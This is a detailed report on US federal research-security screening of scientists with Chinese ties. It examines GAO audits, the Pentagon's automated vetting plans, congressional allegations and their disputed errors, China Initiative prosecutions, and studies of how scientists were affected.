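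In a separate audit in January 2026, GAO examined whether research security reviews are free of discrimination. It looked for five safeguards at the five agencies that fund the most outside research, which do not include Transportation. The ratings were as follows.

| Safeguard | Defense | Energy | NASA | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent review process | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full | Partial |
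| Collecting and using demographic data | None | None | None | Partial | None |
| More than one level of review | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Training staff in nondiscrimination | Partial | Partial | None | None | Full |
| Commitment by agency leaders | None | Full | None | Full | Full |

The second row matters most for automated screening. To find out whether its tool wrongly flags people of Chinese descent more often than others, an agency must know the ethnicity of the people it has screened. GAO rated no agency as fully collecting and using such data. Collecting it raises privacy concerns, and reviewers should not see it when they decide a case, but a separate office could hold the data and compare only the totals.

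None of the five agencies had assessed whether its safeguards work, and the auditors recommended that all of them do so. NASA and NIH agreed, NSF said it would consider it, and the Defense Department did not comment. The Energy Department disagreed, saying it had designed its process to prevent discrimination. But the results of a well-designed process still need to be checked, particularly when software has trouble with common Chinese surnames.

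China was involved in 570 of the 657 allegations (87%) that NIH had recorded by November 2024. Some Chinese programs deliberately seek out ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States, which would raise the number of real cases among them. Reviewers who look harder at Chinese names would also raise the number of allegations. To tell these effects apart, an agency would have to compare how often allegations against different groups turn out to be true.

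In a case from the 2024 audit, the Education Department recorded a person's education in a country of concern as an employee affiliation risk, then decided that it did not matter. NSF, by contrast, forbids its staff to select people by the country where they earned their doctorate. A tool built on the Education Department's approach would flag thousands of American engineers who earned their first degree in China or Iran.

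Scientists may get little help contesting a flag. The university usually responds to the agency on their behalf, and people who spoke to GAO warned that universities may put their relationship with the agency ahead of defending their researchers. NIH officials said individuals could use the agency's appeal process without going through their university, but that nobody had done so.

### The Pentagon's shortage of staff

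The Pentagon has turned to automation after an audit found that too few people were overseeing its research awards. Its inspector general concluded in May 2025 that two overseers were not enough for more than 27,000 academic research awards, C4ISRNET reported. If each worked 2,000 hours a year and did nothing else, they would have just under nine minutes per award. In Porter's model, investigating one doubtful paper takes up to 15 minutes.

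The inspector general also found that about 80% of the sampled Air Force transactions were missing documents. Without those documents, nobody can later show that the checks took place, though their absence does not mean that the researchers had something to hide. Software can help by blocking an award until its file is complete, which does not require advanced AI. The Air Force's small-business program already has a system that alerts staff when an application has not completed its foreign-risk review.

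In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its staff to identify automated vetting tools. These could partly relieve the shortage, because a computer can compare 27,000 disclosure forms with publication records much faster than two people can. But a person must then examine each flag. If a tool flagged 6% of the awards, the two overseers would have about 1,600 cases and two and a half hours for each, enough time to read the original records and contact the university. If the tool flagged individual researchers instead, and each award had several key researchers, the time per flag could easily fall below an hour. The Pentagon therefore needs to know a tool's flag rate before it can decide how many reviewers to hire.

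Automation would not fix the missing documents unless the Pentagon also fixed its filing. A tool that compares a disclosure form with outside records cannot work without the form. It might treat a missing form as an undisclosed tie, and the researcher would be blamed for the agency's poor records.

In August 2026 the Pentagon went further and demanded that 30 universities audit their research partners. This moves much of the work to institutions that know their own researchers and can ask them what a line on a CV means. But universities have a stake in the results. One that depends on Pentagon money may report or end harmless partnerships as a precaution, while another may do a cursory search and report that it found nothing. The results will be comparable only if all 30 use the same definition of a partner and search the same records over the same years.

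### What security clearances do differently

DiMolfetta reported that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency also wants AI to make the small decisions in clearance checks and pass them to a person. But clearance checks have protections that grant screening mostly lacks. Clearance applicants fill in a long questionnaire, sign a release that lets investigators collect records about them, and can expect an interview. An investigator who sees an unexplained trip or foreign bank account can ask about it. Before refusing a clearance, the government normally gives written reasons and a chance to respond. These steps would expose many of the software's small mistakes.

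A small company that applies to the Transportation Department gets no interview, and its funding decision is final. A small decision, such as linking a W. Zhang in Xi'an to an engineer in Ohio, is therefore more dangerous in a grant review than in a clearance check. The department could safely copy the clearance agency's division of labor only if it also questioned applicants. The promise in the headline of DiMolfetta's article, that AI cuts the checks from months to hours, is no evidence that these small decisions are right.

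### Nobody has checked the flags

Auditors can readily find staff shortages, incomplete files and inconsistent procedures through documents and interviews. It is harder to establish whether a flag was correct, and none of these audits tried to do so systematically. In the January 2026 review of small-business programs, GAO counted a practice as fully adopted if the agency provided evidence that it had largely addressed each part. An agency could meet that standard with a spreadsheet in which staff had marked every company's foreign ownership as assessed, even if half of the assessments were wrong.

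GAO reported that by August 2024, EPA was the only one of the 11 agencies that had not identified any risks, although it used counterintelligence support. Its applicants may have had no worrying ties, or its checks may have missed them. Finding out would require reinvestigating a sample of the companies EPA had cleared, because the procedures reveal little about how accurate the checks are.

An audit of that kind would take little work at the Transportation Department. The small-business program makes so few awards that an auditor could recheck every winner in a given year, along with every company the department refused over foreign ties. The auditor would ask each company for an explanation and look up the original record. The files would need to contain whatever the reviewer saw at the time. If that was the output of a generative AI tool, somebody would have to save it within seven days.

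## Past cases of alleged foreign links, including AI-assisted errors

Members of Congress and prosecutors have made public claims about individual scientists' foreign links. Outsiders can check some of these claims against the relevant papers and court outcomes. One of the claims concerns transportation research.

### The director of a University Transportation Center

On March 10, 2026, Representative John Moolenaar asked NSF to pause and review SECURE, a five-year, $67 million program that develops tools and data for judging research security risks. The University of Washington holds $50 million of the awards and Texas A&M University $17 million. Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs a House committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party, argued in his letter that neither university should run such a program while its faculty work with institutions tied to China's military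 (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

One of his examples is the director of the Pacific Northwest Transportation Consortium (PacTrans), a University Transportation Center led by the University of Washington. Moolenaar made three claims:

- In 2025 the director co-authored a paper on AI for self-driving vehicles with researchers from the Beijing Institute of Technology. It is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", seven Chinese universities with close military ties. Moolenaar said the work had clear dual-use implications, meaning that it could serve both civilian and military purposes.
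- The director worked with nearly all of the Seven Sons between 2011 and 2025, which led to almost 100 publications.
- In the same years the director worked on several projects funded by the Transportation Department, some of which were still active.

Moolenaar did not claim that Transportation Department money funded the 2025 paper, or that the director hid a foreign tie, joined a talent program or passed on protected information. The three claims he did make could all be true without any breach of the rules for university grants, because the CHIPS and Science Act protects international publishing unless a malign talent program funds it.

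The letter's notes cite the paper, the director's CV and a search for the director's name in Dimensions. The figure of almost 100 publications depends on that search. It may include some other people's papers, because the director has one of China's most common surnames and, in Porter's comparison, universities' records confirmed only about 70% of Dimensions' attributions. But even if 30% of the attributions were wrong, about 70 papers would remain, or nearly five a year, and Choi found no such errors among the field's most central authors. Moolenaar did not publish the list of papers, which would have let others check the count.

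University spokesman Victor Balta said that the university "takes research security and integrity very seriously" and goes beyond what SECURE recommends, according to The College Fix's *U. Washington responds to congressman’s concerns about ties to Chinese military*. He did not discuss the PacTrans paper in the remarks the outlet published, and the director does not appear to have responded publicly. NSF said it would reply to the committee directly. The PacTrans paper is not among the five lead examples in *Moolenaar Demands the National Science Foundation Suspend Award Funding for Texas A&M* (2026), the House Select Committee on China's press release about the letter.

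No public information connects this allegation with the Transportation Department's AI tool. If the tool flagged the director, a reviewer would need to find out what the director had disclosed, who funded the paper and what each author contributed. A publication database is a poor source for all three, but the disclosure form is in the agency's files and the director could answer the other two questions by email.

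### How the letter describes other papers

Several of the papers in Moolenaar's letter sound more military in his descriptions than in their titles.

| Moolenaar's description | Subject, judging by the title | Chinese partner |
|---|---|---|
| Possible support for "operational research" funded by China's military | A procedure to open blocked heart arteries | An army unit |
| Ceramic composites | A ceramic for dental use | A materials laboratory that does defense research |
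| Use of GPS data | How to model truck drivers' choice of route | National University of Defense Technology |
| Data fusion and deep learning | Connected and self-driving vehicles that share what they sense | Beihang University |
| Thermal infrared imaging | Finding openings in sea ice | National University of Defense Technology |

Moolenaar objects mainly to the partners, and a harmless subject only partly answers that objection. A method for predicting truck routes might also help an army plan its supply lines, and a joint project on dental ceramics can build a relationship that later extends to other materials. But someone who read only his descriptions would probably overestimate the risk. An AI summary could have the same effect if it described the partner in detail and the research only briefly. Showing reviewers each paper's title and abstract would take almost no effort.

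Others treated the allegations as evidence before anyone had investigated them. A day after the letter, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said the allegations highlighted China's "ongoing efforts to penetrate U.S. higher education" (FDD, 2026). In a separate letter in April, two Democrats, Ro Khanna and Grace Meng, urged NSF to keep funding SECURE and warned against policies that would deter Asian American scientists, but they did not address the claims about the University of Washington (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

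Moolenaar had also asked NSF to bar the use of its money for research with any organization on a public US government list. By about July 2026, NSF had announced such a policy, according to the House Select Committee on China. The policy also bars senior and key staff on NSF awards from holding posts at these organizations or taking research support from them. A professor with grants from both NSF and the Transportation Department may therefore have to follow different rules about the same Chinese colleague.

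### The committee's count of 1,400 papers

In September 2025 the same committee, the House Select Committee on the CCP, had published *Fox in the Henhouse*, a longer report on Pentagon-funded research. The committee counted about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon funding or support and involved Chinese institutions. Just over half involved institutions that the committee considers part of China's defense research and industrial base. In *Containment Breach*, a later report on the Energy Department, the committee counted about 4,350 papers, about half of them linked to defense institutions.

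The figures for the Pentagon vary by source. The committee's report refers to more than 300 grants, while The Republic's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* gives some 700 grants worth over $2.5 billion. The report puts the number of defense-linked papers at over 700, while the House Select Committee on China's *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money Used to Fund Chinese* (2025) puts it at about 800.

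The $2.5 billion is the full value of the 700 grants that funded at least one paper with a Chinese co-author, and is likely far more than the Pentagon spent on the joint work. The average grant was about $3.6 million. A grant of that size usually pays for many papers, and perhaps only one of them has a Chinese co-author.

The committee drew its publication data from Dimensions and also credited data and software from Jeff Stoff and LJ Eads, founder of the company Data Abyss. Investigators then researched the Chinese institutions and co-authors, mostly using Chinese-language sources. C4ISRNET reports that the committee used AI tools for part of the work, but the committee has not said which parts, so any mistake in the report could come from the software, the database or the people who wrote it.

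The Pentagon adopted several of the report's recommendations, including automated vetting, according to the House Select Committee on China's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations*.

The committee also proposed a central office to vet applicants for all federal agencies, including small companies in the SBIR program. Automated tools would raise the first flags, and people would analyze the serious ones. A fee of 0.1% to 0.4% on awards would fund the office. The Transportation Department might spend $2.4 million on twelve first-phase SBIR awards, and the fee on those would raise between $2,400 and $9,600. A program this small could hardly pay for its own specialists, so it would gain more from a shared office than a large agency would.

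### Did a Wuhan laboratory sponsor nine essays?

Several university representatives, who asked to remain anonymous because the subject is sensitive, told C4ISRNET that the committee had made two errors. Committee officials declined to comment. The claims can be partly checked against the committee's report and the papers it cites.

The first complaint concerns the Wuhan National Laboratory for Optoelectronics, a state-backed laboratory that studies lasers and other light-based technology. According to the representatives, the committee named the laboratory as the sponsor of a collection of nine essays, although the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors and no US federal funding.

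The published report does not quite match that description. The House Select Committee on the CCP lists at least nine research projects involving American researchers and the laboratory's researchers, and cites nine separate papers. It says two Pentagon research offices funded research with the laboratory, but it does not call the laboratory a sponsor.

One of the nine papers, however, is a collection of essays. *Roadmap on spatiotemporal light fields* (Shen, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) contains 19 short sections by different groups on ways to shape pulses of light. Only one section, on a kind of light vortex, has an author from the Wuhan laboratory. The section's other two authors worked in South Korea and Shanghai, and it acknowledges only Chinese funders. This fits the representatives' complaint except for the number of essays. Most likely, they or the reporter confused the nine papers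 with the sections of this one.

The collection has 45 authors. A database that treats everyone named on a paper as a collaborator would record 990 pairs, but only 41 of those pairs, about 4%, wrote a section together. The Wuhan author would appear to have worked with 44 people, including scientists at Cornell, Stanford and Harvard, but he wrote his section with only two of them. The other 42 may have discussed the collection with him, but being named on the same paper is not evidence that they did.

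This weakens one of the committee's nine examples but not the other eight. Three of those eight are about solar cells made from organic materials, and their titles suggest they are ordinary research papers, whose authors are more likely to have worked together.

At least one more example in the report may have the same problem. The committee cites a 2024 publication, "Special topic on Wide- and ultrawide-bandgap electronic semiconductor devices", to show cooperation between American scientists and Xidian University, which works closely with China's military. The title suggests an editors' introduction to a special issue of a journal. If so, the editors chose and introduced other people's papers, which is a real professional contact but not a joint experiment.

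The case studies also overlap. The committee cites one paper on a flat lens both as an example of work with a Chinese missile developer and as one of the nine Wuhan papers. Citing it twice is legitimate if the paper has authors from both places, but adding up the case studies would double-count it.

### Did the Pentagon fund the transistor paper?

The second complaint concerns a 2025 paper on single-electron transistors, tiny switches that control the flow of individual electrons. The representatives say the committee treated it as a Pentagon-funded project with a Chinese military university when the paper only referred to other work that the US military had funded.

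The report does make the claim they object to. It says the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Navy's international research office funded the paper, and that some of its authors came from the National University of Defense Technology. The committee cites federal spending records for several other papers, but for this one it cites only the paper itself. Readers therefore cannot trace the funding from the report, and the representatives' account of the paper remains unconfirmed.

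The mistake they describe would be easy to make. "The Air Force supported this work" and "this work builds on a method developed with Air Force support" both name a funder, and a program that searches for the name would match both. A language model could distinguish them if given the whole sentence, but not if given only a database field labeled "funder". A hurried person could also confuse them. An agency can check its own grants more reliably than an outsider because it knows which awards it made and can compare the grant numbers.

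### The China Initiative

The errors the representatives describe led to arguments about a report, but similar claims have also led to criminal charges. The Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue trade secret theft and economic espionage for China. Its targets included researchers whom the government suspected of passing on technology. The department ended the program in February 2022. Officials said that grouping cases under that name had helped create a perception of bias against people with ties to China, but maintained that genuine security concerns had motivated the prosecutions.

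The Justice Department never clearly defined what counted as a China Initiative case, so totals vary by source. C4ISRNET puts the number at 77. About 30% of these, or roughly 23, involved academics accused of not disclosing Chinese partners or funding. It adds that often the academics did not have to disclose these ties, or the ties did not exist.

C4ISRNET also says the government charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges. This is hard to reconcile with 23 disclosure cases, unless many of the scientists faced other kinds of charges. It wrongly says that a jury found only one professor guilty, the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber. Juries also convicted Feng Tao of the University of Kansas, whose convictions the courts later overturned, and Mingqing Xiao of Southern Illinois University, who was guilty of tax and foreign bank account offenses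 but not of grant fraud.

The case against Charles Lieber is the strongest of the academic cases. He led a large nanotechnology group at Harvard with money from the Pentagon and NIH. Prosecutors showed that he had also signed a contract with Wuhan University of Technology under the Thousand Talents program, a Chinese government scheme to recruit leading scientists. The contract provided for pay of up to $50,000 a month, plus living expenses and money for a laboratory. Lieber lied to Pentagon investigators when they asked about the program. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of making false statements, filing false tax returns and failing to report a Chinese bank account. Prosecutors did not charge him with espionage or passing on secrets.

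Software might have found the joint laboratory that the Wuhan university had set up using Harvard's name, by searching Chinese web pages or the affiliations listed on papers. The salary, the contract and the bank account were not public, so a tool could at best have produced a lead about the laboratory. An investigator would then have had to ask questions and request bank records. A tool that looked for Chinese surnames or birthplaces would have missed him.

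Prosecutors accused Feng Tao, a chemical engineer, of hiding a second post, at Fuzhou University in China. In April 2022 a jury convicted him of wire fraud and of making a false statement on a university form. The trial judge threw out the fraud convictions that September. In July 2024 an appeals court overturned the remaining conviction because prosecutors had not proved that the statement could have affected a federal funding decision.

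The two men's cases would look similar to a screening program, since each involved a Chinese university post that was missing from an American form. The courts treated them differently because of what the omission affected and what the men said when asked. Publication records do not contain these facts, which come from interviews and from how an agency makes its decisions.

A flag may also have been correct even if the resulting conviction was later overturned. In Tao's case, the appeals court ruled on whether his statement mattered to a funding decision, but an agency may refuse money for reasons that fall well short of a crime. Under the 2026 small-business law, an affiliation with a research institution in China is enough for a refusal, whether or not anyone lied about it. An agency that tested its tool on old prosecutions would have to decide what the tool should detect before it could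 count Tao's case as a hit or a mistake.

### Co-authorship, affiliation and nationality as evidence

Toby Smith, senior vice president at the Association of American Universities, which represents leading research universities, argues that the China Initiative and AI screening share the same faults because both use easily found facts as proxies for risk. He told C4ISRNET that investigators mistook a shared paper for direct contact or shared data, and old ties for current ones, because they relied on co-authorship, affiliation and nationality. AI systems trained on publication and affiliation records "can inherit the same flawed assumptions", he said, so better software alone will not solve the problem.

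The members of Smith's group receive large amounts of federal research money and have an interest in lighter checks. But his point about co-authorship fits the collection on light pulses, where most of the authors did not write with one another. His point about old ties applies to the PacTrans allegation, which covers publications going back to 2011. The Pentagon looks back only five years when it reviews co-authors.

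His argument is weaker when the co-authorship is repeated. One joint paper is little evidence of a working relationship, but dozens with the same few institutions almost certainly reflect real ones. A joint laboratory or a paid post is stronger evidence. These relationships may be legitimate, but a record of them gives a reviewer good reason to ask what they involve.

Invented figures for the earlier group of 1,000 applicants, 10 of whom have a link that warrants action, show how much proxies can differ.

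| Proxy | Real cases it flags | Other applicants it flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has written a paper with someone at a Chinese university | 6 of 10 | 200 of 990 | 3% |
| Has a current post in China that is missing from the form | 3 of 10 | 5 of 990 | 38% |

Screening by co-authorship finds more of the real cases but also flags 200 innocent people. The missing post is a much better reason to question someone, but screening for it would leave seven of the ten real cases undetected. An agency could use co-authorship to decide which records to read first, as long as nobody treats it as a finding. Using nationality to select people for scrutiny would conflict with the nondiscrimination rule in the CHIPS Act, even if it improved the odds of finding a real case.

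Critics also want to know which proxies agencies use. Gisela Perez Kusakawa, who directs the Asian American Scholar Forum, complained that the Pentagon had neither said what data its new tools would collect nor asked affected scientists for their views. The Pentagon replied that it does not disclose the criteria and weights in its threat assessments. Secrecy makes it harder for a dishonest applicant to evade the checks, but it also prevents outsiders from noticing if a tool gives too much weight to a poor proxy. The Pentagon could reduce this problem while keeping the weights secret by letting an independent auditor test the tool.

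### The security case

The argument for closer screening rests on Chinese government policy as well as the Lieber case. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Chinese government directives openly encourage scientists abroad to take part-time or honorary posts in China, carry out commissioned research for Chinese organizations and file patents there. Such ties can look like normal academic work while serving a state program. The committee rejects the charge of racial bias, arguing that the American investigations result from Beijing singling out people of Chinese heritage. Even if that is right, it does not excuse a false match caused by a common name.

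The committee describes two longer relationships. In the first, a Duke University professor had a joint aerodynamics laboratory with Northwestern Polytechnical University, another of the Seven Sons. The professor worked on Pentagon-funded research for years, and papers named the joint laboratory as recently as January 2025. In the second, a scientist at the Carnegie Institution also held a nine-year post at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, starting in 2011. He joined the Thousand Talents program while working on research funded by the Pentagon and other US agencies.

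The committee concludes that such work probably helped China's weapons programs. Its evidence for the ties is stronger than its evidence for their effects, because named laboratories and appointments are easy to confirm, while the claim about weapons relies partly on Chinese institutions' and news outlets' accounts of their own success, which they have reason to exaggerate. The committee also says it is unclear whether the Duke professor was formally "key personnel" on his awards. If he was not, even a perfect check of key personnel would have missed him.

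Some ties are public but hard to see in English. One laboratory at Central South University has "national defense" in its Chinese name, but its English publications often leave those words out. The committee found similar omissions elsewhere, which a tool that reads Chinese would catch. The dental ceramics paper in Moolenaar's letter involved this laboratory, so even a correct match to a defense laboratory does not show what the scientists did together.

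Other ties leave no trace online. Stoff told C4ISRNET that not all harmful ties are "machine-readable", and Cattler said people sometimes deceive screeners. But Cattler also said the goal cannot be to close American research to the world.

The committee's proposed SAFE Research Act would give agencies less discretion. It would bar every federal agency from funding a project whose leader had a formal teaching, research, advisory or other collaboration with a hostile foreign entity in the past five years, unless the agency head granted a waiver. If Congress passed it, a transportation center could lose its grant over collaborations like those alleged at PacTrans, or because a database wrongly counted contributors to a collection as collaborators.

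### What selected cases can reveal about error rates

The disputed examples don't give a reliable error rate for the 1,400 papers. The main list in *Fox in the Henhouse* has 19 case studies, and the university representatives dispute two, or about 11%. But the committee chose those cases because they looked alarming, and the representatives presumably picked the mistakes that were easiest to explain. Some case studies cover one paper and another covers nine, so the right denominator is also unclear. The true error rate could be much lower or much higher than 11%.

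Checking a random sample would give a usable estimate of the error rate. A checker could draw 100 of the 1,400 papers and read each one to confirm who worked with whom and who funded the work. At 15 minutes a paper, this would take 25 hours. If the committee was wrong about 10 of the 100, the error rate for all 1,400 would probably be between 5% and 18%. The committee could do this itself or publish its full list so that others could.

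Even that sample would show only how often the committee misread a paper, not how many harmful ties never led to a paper. Prosecutions can confirm that someone hid a contract, but prosecutors bring only the cases they know about and think they can win. Neither source includes the thousands of scientists whom nobody suspected, so neither can show what share of innocent people a tool would flag.

Past cases are more useful for testing the tool. The Transportation Department could give it the collection on light pulses and see whether it reports the American contributors as partners of the Wuhan laboratory. The department could also enter what was public about Lieber before his arrest in January 2020 and see whether the tool finds the joint laboratory. The tool would need fixing if it failed either test, and it might still make many other mistakes even if it passed both.

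## Surveys and publication studies of the effect on scientists

Scrutiny of foreign ties can also lead researchers who have not been accused of anything to stop applying for federal money, drop a Chinese collaborator or leave the country. Most studies of these effects cover the China Initiative and the investigations that NIH began in 2018, in which scientists could lose their jobs or go to prison. Screening before an award is milder, because the worst outcome is usually a lost grant. But it applies to every applicant, while the investigations reached a few hundred people.

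### Surveys of scientists of Chinese descent

The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group founded after the arrest of the MIT engineer Gang Chen, surveyed university faculty online from December 2021 to March 2022. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Chen during those months. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, analyzed the answers of 1,304 faculty members of Chinese descent:

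- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers in the United States (51% felt unsafe and 21% were unsure);
- 65% worried about collaborating with China;
- 42% were afraid to conduct research;
- 45% of those who had ever held a federal grant had considered avoiding federal grant applications because of the political climate;
- 61% had thought about leaving the country.

The 45% includes professors who once thought about avoiding federal grants but applied anyway. The response rate is unknown because the Forum asked its members and 11 professional associations to pass on the survey link. Xie and colleagues warn that people who felt affected were more likely to respond and that respondents knew the purpose of the survey, both of which would exaggerate the harm.

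Engineers and computer scientists made up 35% of the sample but only 18% of a comparable group in census data. Their odds of thinking about avoiding federal grants were about 1.6 times those of mathematicians and physical scientists. Their overrepresentation probably raises the overall figures, but engineers are also the most likely to apply for transportation research money.

Two surveys from 2021 had similar results. The University of Michigan invited 927 members of Asian and Chinese faculty associations at five universities to take one. The University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organization, worked together on the other, *Racial Profiling Among Scientists*, which also included scientists of other backgrounds. The Arizona results in the table are for Chinese respondents only.

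| | Scholar Forum | Michigan | Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1,304 | 295 | 1,949, including non-Chinese scientists |
| Response rate | Unknown | 32% | 6.8% |
| Safety | 51% felt unsafe | 59% did not feel safe | 51% feared government surveillance |
| Federal grants | 34% of all respondents had considered avoiding them | 28% had considered avoiding them | 38% had more trouble getting research funding because of their race or origin |
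| Leaving | 46% had thought of moving to Asia | 32% had thought of moving to Asia | 42% said investigations had affected their plans to stay |

The agreement among the three surveys is only modest evidence that they are accurate, because all three could overstate fear for the same reasons. But even if everyone who ignored the Michigan survey's invitation felt safe, about 19% of the people invited did not, and about 9% had considered avoiding federal grants.

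Among respondents to the Forum's survey who intended to avoid federal grants, 84% cited fear of legal liability for mistakes on forms and disclosures as a reason, and 66% cited worry that their Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion. A screening tool that compares each form with thousands of outside records could increase the fear of liability. An agency could reduce that fear by letting applicants correct an omission without penalty.

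The survey also asked about a practice closer to routine vetting, inquiries from respondents' own universities about their disclosures. In the previous two years, 42% of respondents had received one. After adjustment for other differences, including how afraid respondents were, these people were no more likely than others to consider avoiding grants or leaving. If inquiries discourage people by frightening them, adjusting for fear would hide the effect.

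These surveys are now more than four years old. More recently, *China Initiative 2.0* (Seth, 2026) quotes Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now in private practice, as seeing a "large uptick" in investigations of researchers with links to China, most of which had not led to charges. One lawyer's clients can't show how many cases there are, but they suggest that the fear did not end with the China Initiative.

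### Research output before and after the investigations

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups of life scientists in the United States. The 35,140 scientists in the first group had written at least one paper with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The 78,086 in the second had worked with other foreign scientists but not with anyone in China. The paper treated 2015–2018 as the period before the NIH investigations and 2019–2021 as the period after.

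The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group of interest:

effect = (after − before, with Chinese co-authors) − (after − before, other foreign co-authors)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as recent papers having had less time to collect citations. Citations to a year's papers fell from an average of 384 per scientist to 147 in the first group, and from 114 to 48 in the second. If the first group's citations had fallen by the same proportion as the second's, they would have dropped to about 161, so the actual figure was about 9% lower. After adjustment for ethnicity and earlier output, the estimated loss was about 10% of citations but only about 2% of papers in biomedical journals.

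Few of these scientists were under investigation. The known NIH cases involved 214 scientists by July 2021, at most 0.6% of the first group, so most of the decline must have come from scientists outside those cases. In interviews with 12 scientists, several said they had become reluctant to start projects with Chinese partners. Some thought that working with China while holding federal grants was allowed but risky, because any reporting mistake might bring intense scrutiny. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of them had almost closed their laboratory.

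The pandemic is the main rival explanation, because China's strict border controls may have hurt scientists who worked with partners there more than other scientists. Jia and colleagues point out that the decline began with papers from 2019 and was larger in fields that depend more on NIH money. This evidence only partly weakens the pandemic explanation, because 2019 papers collected many of their citations during the pandemic. The loss was no worse at universities where the press had reported an investigation, so the cause may have been a change in the general political climate rather than investigations at particular universities.

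American scientists with Chinese partners may have lost citations without any change in the quality of their work. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, found that scientists in China cited American papers less after 2016, relative to British ones. Americans with Chinese partners probably have more readers in China, so this drop would have affected them more than other American scientists.

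Flynn and colleagues also studied output, using data that end in 2019, before the pandemic. They matched 45,177 US-based researchers with Chinese names to 228,139 similar researchers with other names. After 2016, the researchers with Chinese names published about 8% fewer papers than expected, and about 11% fewer in American journals. They also stopped publishing at a 10% higher rate. This is a larger loss of papers than Jia and colleagues found, but the results are not directly comparable because Flynn and colleagues grouped researchers by name, while Jia and colleagues grouped them by collaborators.

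The decline began about two years before the China Initiative. It was about the same for researchers with no recorded Chinese co-authors, grants, addresses or citations as for those with such ties. Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility, rather than any one policy, discouraged people. If so, milder checks alone might not remove the effect, and a screening tool could add to it even if it never flagged anyone wrongly. A shortage of students may also have contributed to the decline. Many research groups rely on ethnically Chinese students, who became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programs.

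### Federal funding

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,926 scientists in the United States who had written at least three papers with Chinese co-authors to 13,685 similar scientists who had worked with other foreign partners. After 2018, the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the second. By the end of 2021, about 8% of the first group had stopped publishing, against 5% of the second.

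Many scientists changed topics. Those who did lost little or no federal funding relative to the comparison group, but changing topics did not clearly protect Asian or early-career scientists, so an engineer in either group might give up promising work and still lose funding.

The study can't show whether scientists applied for fewer grants or agencies rejected more of their applications. Fewer applications would be a deterrent effect, while more rejections could reflect bias or justified refusals. Xie and colleagues cite some evidence of fewer applications, a 17% fall in applications to NSF between 2011 and 2020 and a 28% fall among Asian American scientists, but that period began seven years before the investigations. Agencies could settle the question with their records of unsuccessful applications, which public grant databases leave out.

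China's national science foundation supported the study by Li and colleagues, and two of the four authors work at Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is on the Pentagon's Section 1286 list. These ties are a reason for other researchers to repeat the analysis. Under the Pentagon's co-author rule, this paper alone would probably lead to a condition on any Pentagon research award to the study's co-author at Northwestern University.

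Researchers in China were also affected. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) estimate that those who had worked with Americans lost 6% of their yearly citations, compared with those who had worked with Europeans. Jia and colleagues found that the fields with the largest losses grew more slowly in both China and the United States.

### Have scientists left?

Xie and colleagues used publication records to count scientists with Chinese surnames who switched from an American affiliation to a Chinese one. The number rose 40%, from 1,062 in 2018 to 1,490 in 2021. But it had already risen 49% in the previous three years, so the investigations can explain at most part of the trend.

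Figures on where Chinese AI researchers work seem to conflict. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were in China and three were elsewhere. But among all NeurIPS authors educated in China, the share working in China rose from about 30% in 2019 to 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025, according to figures from The Economist that C4ISRNET reports.

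Both can be true because the first figure is based on the same people over time and the second on a new group of authors each time. Suppose 30 Chinese-educated authors worked in China in 2019 and 70 worked abroad. If the 70 all stayed abroad and the number in China grew to 149, the share in China would reach 68% without anyone moving. But some people did move. The share of Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees who were back in China rose from 12% to 28%, according to The Economist. Researchers who had returned mentioned good jobs, interesting opportunities and family.

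Neither series isolates the effect of vetting, because neither has a comparison group of similar researchers who faced no scrutiny. Visa delays, pandemic travel rules and the growth of China's AI industry also affected the same people. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 work for companies and may never apply for a federal grant. Some people would have left anyway. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) found that 20% to 30% of people with American doctorates related to AI had left within 15 years. At an even rate, that would be 8% to 12% in six years, close to the 13 out of 100 who left American institutions in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample.

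Counts of people still in the country can also mislead, because they leave out those who have already left. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) found 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States, about half of whom had started since 2018. This shows that universities kept hiring, but not how many professors had left.

A falling share of joint papers is also weak evidence of withdrawal. According to *The Securitization of Science* (2026), papers with only Chinese institutions rose from 77% of China's output in 2018 to 82% in 2025. The number of papers with foreign partners still grew, from about 140,000 to 230,000, because China's total output more than doubled.

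Newer surveys will also have to account for the federal funding cuts of early 2025. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists soon after the cuts. The share who said they were likely to stay in the United States was 21 percentage points lower than the share who recalled feeling that way six months earlier. A Chinese postdoc who now plans to leave may be worried about screening, funding or both.

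An agency could measure the effect of screening more directly by introducing its tool in some programs before others. It could then compare how many people applied to each, and who they were. This would work only if applicants knew which programs used the tool.

### The dispute over secret criteria

Kusakawa told C4ISRNET that the Pentagon's silence about what data its new tools will use heightens fears of ethnic profiling. The Pentagon answered only that it keeps its criteria and weights secret.

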